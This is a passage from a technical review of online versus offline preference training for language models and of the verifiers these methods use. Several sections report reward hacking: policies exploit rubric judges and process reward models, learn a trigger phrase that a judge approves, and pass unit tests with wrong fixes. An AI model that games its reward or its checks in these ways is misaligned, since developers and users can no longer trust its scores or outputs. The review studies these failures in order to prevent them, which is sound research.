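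Online training clearly outperformed offline DPO when the true judge scored the new responses. When a reward model trained only on the preference dataset scored them, online training did worse than offline DPO, by 13 points for the smaller model and 29 for the larger. The reward model's scores kept rising as the true judge's scores fell. New responses therefore helped only when the verifier could judge them accurately.

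Training in repeated rounds, each starting from the latest policy, also helped. With the true judge, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% after one round of online training to 93.8% after three. Offline training with regenerated responses also improved with each round, and its gap with online training narrowed.

### How new samples improve coverage

Suppose a particular good answer has a probability of 1% under the starting model and 50% under the optimal policy. A thousand pairs sampled from the starting model contain the answer about 20 times. If training on them raises its probability to 10%, the next thousand pairs contain it about 200 times, which cuts the error in estimating its quality to roughly a third. Offline training has only the original 20 or so examples, however many passes it makes over them.

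*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) proves that online DPO can improve its coverage from round to round without any special exploration method. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the optimal one and covers the optimal policy's responses better. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the next update more accurate. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until the batch size limits further progress.

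Let C measure how poor coverage can be at the start (1 is perfect), R be an upper bound on the starting distance from the optimal policy's parameters, and ε be the target error. Ignoring constants and minor factors, offline DPO needs at least C/ε² pairs in the worst case, while online DPO needs R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 pairs for offline DPO and about 3,900 for online DPO.

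Both methods still need about C pairs to begin learning, so new samples don't make up for a poor starting model. Kim and colleagues show that a carefully designed fixed set of responses can. If this set supplies half of each batch, two rounds are enough and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on C. The proofs assume accurate labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a simplified policy with fixed features, so they don't predict how many pairs a real language model needs.

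Online DPO beat offline DPO in two experiments, as expected. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, generating two new responses per prompt in each round and labeling them with a reward model. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. The online run received new labels in every round, so better coverage may not explain its whole lead. In a summarization test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO reused the first round's pairs for five passes. It stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while online DPO ended well ahead.

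## What can serve as the verifier, and how does its type change the choice of method?

Online training and search both need a verifier that works without people. This is easy for some tasks, such as math problems, where a program can compare the answer with an answer key. Developers need a model to judge qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

| Verifier | Output | When it can score | Cost per judgment | Typical error | Methods that can use it |
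|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Choice or ranking | Before training, in batches | A person's time | Disagreement between raters | Offline DPO; fitting a reward model for RLHF or search |
| Scalar reward model | One number | At any time, on complete responses | One pass through a network | Rewards length and other surface features | All three |
| Implicit reward | One number | At any time, even on unfinished text | One pass through each of two models | Unreliable far from its training pairs | Mainly search |
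| Judging language model | Choice, score or checklist | At any time, but slowly | A large model's written verdict | Accepts too much | All three |
| Answer matching | Right or wrong | Once there is a final answer | Almost nothing | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | RL and DPO; search only if the answer is already known |
| Unit tests | Pass or fail | Once the program runs | Running the program | Accept mistakes that no test covers | RL and DPO; search if tests are available |
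| Process reward model | A number for each step | While the model is writing | One pass through a network | Rewards the style of reasoning | Search and RL; DPO through pairs of steps |

Answer matching needs a known correct answer, which exists for training problems but not for a question a user has just asked. It can therefore be used to train a policy that solves new problems, but not to choose among answers to those problems in best-of-N.

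### People, reward models and the implicit reward

People can judge almost any quality, and the labeling format affects how much information each judgment provides. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) used best-worst scaling, in which an annotator sees four texts and picks the two extremes, settling five of the six possible pairwise comparisons.

Reddy and colleagues had three commercial language models take turns picking the most and least biased sentences in 9,000 groups of four, then trained a network with only 0.1 billion parameters to predict the resulting scores. Its rank correlation with a separate measure of attacks on identity groups was only 0.47, but the best of five existing models reached 0.38. They used this network as the reward model to train the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. GRPO did better than PPO on every bias benchmark, and better than a DPO variant. The comparison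 with DPO doesn't isolate the algorithm, because DPO learned from prepared pairs instead of the reward model. Still, the study shows that a verifier can be far smaller than the policy it trains.

A scalar reward model can mistakenly reward surface features such as length. For chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model that favors long answers, and responses generally grew longer during online training. To compensate, they chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward.

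The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model can also serve as a verifier, but it is of little use for RLHF. If the reference model and β stay the same, the optimal policy for this reward is π_ref · exp(log(π_DPO/π_ref)), which equals π_DPO, the model that supplied the reward. The implicit reward is more useful for steering a different model, as in the weak-to-strong search described earlier.

### Judging language models and rubrics

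A judging language model reads a prompt and a response, then gives a verdict such as a score from 1 to 10. It can follow written instructions and needs no preference data for the task. However, it may have to write an explanation for every response, which makes it slower than a reward model of the same size.

A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. In one version, a judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives weight 1.0 to recommending emergency care, 0.7 to mentioning other warning signs and 0.3 to using plain language. A response that meets only the first and last criteria gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65.

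In another version, which did better overall, the judge gets the whole rubric and returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then tested the model on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
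| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favor models trained on them. But rubric rewards also beat plain ratings by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In a separate test of the judges, rubrics helped the smallest ones most.

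A policy can learn to exploit a rubric judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies rechecked the judgments. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria on medical prompts, and the stronger judge wrongly credited 4.8%.

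The weak judge became less reliable as training went on. All three frontier models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited at first, and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

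A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. After training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% covered errors or unwanted content. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their evidence that the unbalanced rubrics caused this decline is correlational.

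One precaution is to compare the training judge with an independent one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades responses every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family, so a score that rises only with the training judge is a warning sign. *Judging the Judges* (2026) covers a method that uses several judges together as the training signal. However, judges often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

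### Answer checkers and unit tests

Answer matching usually errs by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. A checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, so its settings matter. Four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form.

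The choice of questions also matters. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training data because a model can guess the right option without useful reasoning. They also removed proofs, which answer matching can't check.

When unit tests misjudge a program, they usually accept a wrong one because no test covers its mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

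False positives, which are wrong responses that the verifier accepts, matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 4.75% of all its programs are wrong but pass, so nearly half of the passing programs are wrong. A search that returns the first passing program fails about half the time, however many samples it draws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a 2024 result that false positives cap how well this kind of search can do, no matter how much compute it uses.

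Training tolerates such errors better because it averages over many judgments. In this example, a correct program is still 20 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the average update favors correct programs. False negatives, correct responses that the verifier rejects, do less harm to search. If the tests rejected half of the correct programs and all of the wrong ones, search would need about twice as many samples, but the program it returned would be correct.

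### Random errors and exploitable errors

For right-or-wrong rewards, a simple formula describes the effect of random errors on reinforcement learning:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the average reward of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, so a perfect verifier has J = 1. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below zero it favors wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can lower final accuracy if the run has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

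Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems and corrupted some of the test results. When they inverted all the results for 20% of response groups, the final score, roughly the share of tests passed, stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so the average update, before clipping, keeps its direction and 60% of its size.

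Inverting the results of individual responses did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although this setting had only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, with one run each.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) planted systematic errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. False negatives acted much like random noise. False positives tied to the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. But when the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. The damage therefore depends on the pattern of errors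 as well as their rate.

Judging models have accidental triggers, which are inputs they approve regardless of quality. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge approved phrases that usually introduce reasoning, even when no reasoning followed, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Online RL and online DPO can amplify a rare trigger like this, because a response that earns a high score becomes more likely in the next batch. Offline DPO no longer uses the verifier once the pairs are labeled, so it can learn only from mistakes already in the data. Best-of-N finds a trigger only if the unchanged model happens to write it. So a developer with an exploitable judge has a reason to avoid long online runs, even when fresh responses would otherwise help.

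*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based math verifiers were more accurate than rules in static tests but easier to exploit during training. It recommends using rules where they work well, and elsewhere using a hybrid in which a model recovers correct answers the rules miss. Gupta and Joshi report that one hybrid added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

### Process reward models

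If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, answer matching gives the whole solution a reward of zero. A process reward model scores each step, so it can credit the first six. It is therefore well suited to guiding beam search, which can drop a bad solution before it is complete. In reinforcement learning, it can give different steps different rewards. DPO can also use step-level judgments. Guan and colleagues describe a method that uses tree search to find pairs of better and worse steps, then trains on them.

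Scoring a step takes little compute, but labeling every step is expensive, and the labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a public dataset of judged math steps, are wrong. A process reward model can also reward the appearance of reasoning. When researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained with GRPO against such a model, 43% of the policy's reward gain disappeared.

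In another experiment in the review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school math fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when it was trained with a process reward model as its main reward. The same project avoided this by using the process reward model only when every response in a group failed, a case where GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards has no training signal.

### Combining two verifiers in one model

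Most assistants have to answer both math questions and open-ended requests. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, using answer matching as the verifier for math problems and the reward model Athene-RM-8B for prompts from real chats. MATH500 and AMC23 test math, while Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge responses to difficult user requests.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
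|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 57.1 |
| Chat first, then math | 54.7% | 30.4% | 62.3 |
| Math first, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 61.2 |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points. Training on math and chat together kept nearly all of the math gain and beat chat-only training on Arena-Hard. Finishing with a stage of chat training, however, erased the math gains. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that math training helps on Arena-Hard because some of its requests involve math or code.

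The experiment shows that a chat reward model can't be relied on to preserve skills its training prompts don't test. Because the chat runs changed both the verifier and the prompts, the drop in math ability can't be attributed to the reward model itself.

Online DPO simplifies this combination. Each pair compares two responses to the same prompt, scored by the same verifier, so the two kinds of reward don't need a common scale. In PPO, a reward model with scores from −5 to 5 could outweigh a checker that gives only 0 or 1, unless the developer rescales the rewards.

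### DPO and PPO with near-perfect tests

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on programming problems, where they considered test-case feedback nearly perfect. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while iterative DPO used tests to label new samples. All the results are for CodeLlama-34B.

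| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests validation | CodeContests test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored programs | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are pass@5. The CodeContests measure, 10@1k, includes a search. The model writes 1,000 programs per problem, a filter runs them on the public tests in the problem description, and only ten go on to the final evaluation. PPO therefore gave the same search better candidates. PPO's score of 22.4% also beat the 16.4% of AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system.

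Accurate feedback didn't make DPO work here, and the untuned PPO run described earlier shows that it wasn't enough for PPO either.

In Meta's 2025 math experiments, by contrast, online DPO with answer matching as the verifier reached 58.7% on MATH500 and GRPO reached 58.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Both studies had a reliable right-or-wrong signal, so the type of verifier can't explain why DPO failed in one and succeeded in the other.

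The source of the chosen responses is a more likely explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the current policy, and skipped any problem without both. Their starting model already solved almost half of MATH500, so it often produced usable pairs. The fine-tuned CodeLlama solved only 0.9% of CodeContests problems in ten attempts, so correct samples were scarce. When the model had no correct sample on APPS, Xu and colleagues used stored solutions, which the policy may have been very unlikely to write.

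The studies also differ in more than their data. Xu and colleagues' code experiments used PPO for reinforcement learning, while Meta's math experiments used GRPO. Xu and colleagues put much of their effort into improving PPO, whereas Meta's team worked on stabilizing DPO. In Meta's math runs, online DPO with a fixed reference model risked a collapse in response length that also lowered the validation reward. Updating the reference along with the generator reduced this risk. DPO's poor results on code therefore don't show that it is unsuited to programmatic checks, but they are a reason not to train it on correct answers far from what the model would write.

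## Does online training beat offline training when the rest is held equal?

Online training beats offline training in most controlled experiments, provided the verifier stays accurate on the policy's new responses. But the results range from a 30-point lead for online training to a deficit almost as large, partly because the experiments differ in what they hold equal.

### Why the comparison is difficult

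In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on dialogue by training Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF preferences. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than offline DPO's in 42% of comparisons, worse in 30% and tied in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

PPO trains on fresh responses and offline DPO doesn't, but the two also differ in their loss, use of a reward model, tuning and compute. Iterative DPO helps separate these factors because it keeps DPO's loss but trains on the model's own responses. Under a reward model not used in training, offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Replacing the stored pairs with newly generated and labeled ones therefore accounted for about 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. The rest could come from the loss, the tuning or how often each method refreshed its responses.

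Even when online and offline training use the same loss, an experimenter has to decide what else to hold equal. A reward model fitted to 10,000 human labels can score millions of new responses, so two runs with the same human labels may use very different amounts of compute. Runs matched on the number of updates may still end at very different distances from the reference model.

### The same loss, online and offline

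In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) kept both the loss and the preference labels fixed. They used IPO, which can train on either stored or fresh pairs. They also used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, and relabeled four public datasets with it: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena.

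The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online runs first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy. Neither approach had further access to the judge's preferences during training.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. A higher learning rate moves a policy away from that model in fewer updates, so in a comparison after equal numbers of updates, one policy could look better only because it had moved faster. They used the judge to measure each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

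In both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain why the offline runs did worse. They covered three learning rates, three regularization strengths and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 updates, while the online runs used one configuration that earlier work had tuned on summarization. The comparison deliberately ignores compute, so it can't show whether the better policy was worth the compute it took to train. The models were also small even for 2024, and a simulated judge may be easier to learn from than people.

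### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved data. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model and all the updates are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the policy saw the same responses. The shuffled data brought offline training close to online training only on Chat Arena. Light shuffling did little harm, so the responses need to come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the latest one.

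Low-quality responses in the original datasets didn't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and the judge labeled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Better chosen responses helped DPO in the earlier result, but here both responses in each pair came from the same strong policy. IPO and DPO learn from the difference between two responses, so whatever the two share largely cancels out, including most of what made that policy good.

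Another possible explanation is that online training gets a better signal from its labels, which come from a separate preference model. An IPO-trained policy can also act as a classifier by picking the response with the higher implicit reward, but the preference models were more accurate, at 70% to 90% on their training data. However, a policy's accuracy as a classifier barely predicted the quality of its responses. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies only about half, no better than guessing, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Accuracy and win rate were also almost unrelated among the offline runs.

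An online policy trains on pairs it has just written, so its training does little to teach it to rank old responses. Once it learns to avoid a mistake, that mistake becomes rarer in the next batch. Offline training reuses the same pairs, and the policy can learn to rank them correctly without making the chosen responses more likely. Likelihood displacement occurred in every run and was greatest in offline training. No policy did significantly better than chance at ranking pairs of its own responses, so even the online policies were probably far from optimal.

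To test whether the contrastive loss caused the gap, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses. The gap remained on most of the data, but on Chat Arena offline training did as well as online training or slightly better. With this simpler loss, offline training on shuffled online data also matched online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that raise the probability of one response and lower that of another.

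The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap between online and offline training. Policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed it, but slowly. The advantage of online training over training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of the three tasks, which suggests that a wide range of responses becomes more useful as models grow.

Offline training benefited most from data close to the starting model's own output. Pairs with at least one response from that model worked better than pairs written entirely by later, stronger policies. The original datasets were hard to beat, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on both responses in every pair. A large quality difference between the two responses didn't help when both were far from what the starting model would write.

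### How often to refresh the responses

In a 2025 experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied the refresh interval for DPO on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the offline run trained on the starting model's own responses, so it didn't have the disadvantage of using data from an unrelated model.

In the table, MATH500 and NuminaMath show accuracy on math problems. AlpacaEval shows the length-adjusted win rate with the GPT-4-1106 judge.

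| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not run | not run | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

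Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. Occasional refreshes made up nearly all the difference. This agrees with DeepMind's shuffling test, where slightly old responses did no harm. Refreshing only occasionally also makes training easier to organize, because the generator can prepare responses for many updates in parallel.

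The useful interval between refreshes depends on the number of prompts. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so the trainer went through the whole set in about 32 updates. An interval of 100 updates would have meant about three passes over the same responses. The math runs had over 250,000 problems in batches of 64, so the trainer used about 6,400 problems between refreshes and didn't have to reuse any responses.

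The chat comparison isolates the effect of online training better than the math comparison. On math, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during online and semi-online DPO but not during offline DPO, so some of the five-point gap may come from that difference. On chat, where the gap was 30 points, all the DPO runs kept the reference model fixed and used the same learning rate, batch size and β.

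On chat, however, online DPO learns from many more judged responses as well as fresher ones. A full run of 1,500 updates visits each prompt about 48 times. Online DPO generates and scores new responses on every visit, whereas offline DPO has to reuse stored ones. Meta's design can't separate these two advantages, but DeepMind's shuffling test did, and it showed that timing mattered even when the set of responses was identical.

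The differences between online DPO and GRPO are harder to interpret. On math, they are about as large as the reported standard errors, which reflect variation between repeated answers but not between training runs. On chat, online DPO led by eight points, but GRPO used a different β. GRPO's MATH500 score also changed with group size, from 55.7% with four responses per problem to 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The experiment therefore supports the claim that refreshing matters more than the choice between these two losses, but it doesn't establish that online DPO is better than GRPO.

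### Collapsing length and entropy

A policy that trains on its own responses can also amplify its existing tendencies. This is probably how the length collapse in Meta's math runs, mentioned earlier, began. Early in training, short answers were correct more often than long ones, and in the unstable runs the policy came to favor short answers too strongly. In stable runs, answers gradually grew longer.

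Average entropy also fell sharply in the math runs with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, even when answer length was stable. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so there are few contrasts between right and wrong answers to learn from.

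Lanchantin and colleagues saw no such fall in entropy in offline DPO, but they measured it on responses from the generator, which never changes in offline training, so they may have missed a loss of variety in the trained policy. Adding a reward for high entropy didn't reliably solve the problem in online training. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because the reward model gave graded scores instead of marking responses right or wrong.

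Likelihood displacement, a fall in the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, was mild during online and semi-online DPO, and adding a supervised term to counter it brought no benefit. Some DPO runs still diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising a constant in the optimizer that damps updates when gradients are very small.

### When offline training does as well or better

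In the NVIDIA experiments described earlier, Sun and colleagues found that online training won when the true judge scored the new responses, but lost to offline DPO by 13 to 29 points when a reward model fitted to the existing pairs scored them. The first comparison gives online training an advantage, because the judge labels every new response, while the offline run has only a fixed set of labels.

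With the fitted reward model, both methods depend on the same labels. Tang and colleagues at DeepMind held the labels equal in a similar way, yet online training won. The two studies used different prompts. NVIDIA used real chatbot conversations, and online training's lead at DeepMind was also smaller on chatbot data. Open-ended conversations may be harder for a learned verifier to judge than summaries. The teams also used different losses, model sizes and kinds of preference model, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

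*CroCo* (2026) also found that offline DPO did better when an existing reward model scored both methods' responses. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 points above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it and varied more. *CroCo* argues that online training exploits the biases of a reward model from outside the policy. That can't be a general rule, because online training won easily in Meta's chat runs, which also used an outside reward model. *CroCo* trains across languages, where its reward model may be less reliable, and a half-point difference is small in any case.

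*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, September 2026) suggests that some of the online advantage comes from better labels rather than fresh responses. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts, using a larger reward model's scores as ground truth. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes, although its preference model started from the same checkpoint and used the same training pairs as offline DPO. That preference model was also more accurate on newly generated responses than the DPO-trained policy's implicit reward.

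Zhang and colleagues then used the better labels in offline training. Their method, DP3O, fits a preference model to the dataset and uses it to estimate how likely each response is to win. The policy trains on a blend of these probabilities and the original labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, training on that probability alone would push the implicit-reward gap toward 0.85, whereas training on an ordinary DPO label always pushes the gap wider. In tests on chat and other tasks, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

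The result means that a comparison between iterative DPO and ordinary offline DPO can overstate the value of fresh responses, because the iterative method also gets a separate preference model. It doesn't show that fresh responses are useless, because DP3O learns its preference model from a helper language model, which may contribute knowledge that the policy lacks.

### Offline training for research agents

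Agents that take many steps should be hard to train offline, because a wrong search at step three leads to pages that no stored example contains. Zhao and colleagues warn that a fixed set of comparisons may miss failures that appear only when the model acts on its own. Online training would expose those failures, but each attempt requires real web searches.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent entirely offline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions, most of them on synthetic questions that took a stronger model about 11 tool calls each. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total, and used these pairs for one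 round of DPO.

The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning. All six benchmarks consist of research tasks or difficult questions, and scores are the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
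| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent trained partly online. Offline training can produce a competitive agent, but these systems differ in their base models and training data, so the scores don't measure what online training would have added to OffSeeker. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from fine-tuning on good examples, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points.

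OffSeeker's pairs are also consistent with DeepMind's advice about offline data. The agent itself generated both attempts in each pair just before DPO began, so the data were offline but close to the policy.

The same paper reports scores for two other systems before and after online reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1, but DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter agent for 50 updates, mainly to measure its cost, and didn't include the result in their benchmark comparison. A direct test would train one copy of OffSeeker's fine-tuned model online and another offline on the same tasks, with enough updates and tuning for each method to reach its best score.

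## Why would online training help if sampling adds no new preference data?

In the DeepMind comparison, online training did better than offline training, although both used the same preference labels. This seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, which holds that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. A reward model is trained on thousands of human choices, so its scores for new responses contain no information about people's preferences beyond what was in those choices and the pretrained model, and DPO uses both of these too.

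Online training brings in outside information if a person, a unit test or a reward model trained on other data scores the new responses. That makes Meta's large online gains easier to explain. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case, in which online and offline training use the same preference pairs. They note that a common argument for online training, that learners see their own mistakes and practice recovering from them, doesn't obviously apply to a language model that can't delete what it has written. They proved that training a reward model first makes no difference under ideal conditions, but it made a clear difference in their experiments.

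### When RLHF and DPO have the same optimum

The simpler of their two theorems leaves out the reference model, sets β to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The proof has three steps:

1. Any policy can act as a reward model by scoring each response with its log-probability. Fitting these scores to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss is DPO without a reference model.
2. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy. The two methods then minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best fit.
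3. Reinforcement learning turns the scores into a distribution proportional to exp(score). Because the scores are log-probabilities, this step returns the policy they came from.

For example, if the best-fitting policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their rewards are −1.61, −1.20 and −0.69. Exponentiating these rewards recovers the original probabilities. This holds for any dataset, however small or patchy.

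A second theorem extends this to RLHF and DPO with a reference model. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the policies that would fit the data best if any policy were allowed. Both theorems assume exact optimization.

The theorems establish that two sets of optimal policies are equal, but they don't determine which of those policies a training run finds. The earlier three-response counterexample is consistent with the theorems because it required the reference probability of y₃ to be exactly zero.

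*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when the models can't represent everything they need to, assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimization.

| What the models can represent | Which method ends up better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO can't always catch up |
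| The optimal policy only | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither, but both models have the same limits | RLHF and offline DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and their limits differ | Either can win |

Experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters also covered some of these cases. RLHF with an accurate reward model beat online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when only the reward model's last block and output layer were trained. But developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same network, so a difference in capacity can't be the general explanation.

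### The same pairs and the same loss

Swamy and colleagues tried to match the conditions of their theorems. They used a public dataset of about 93,000 human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the reward model on the same pairs as the policy, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and adding one linear layer. They trained every policy with the DPO loss and the same settings.

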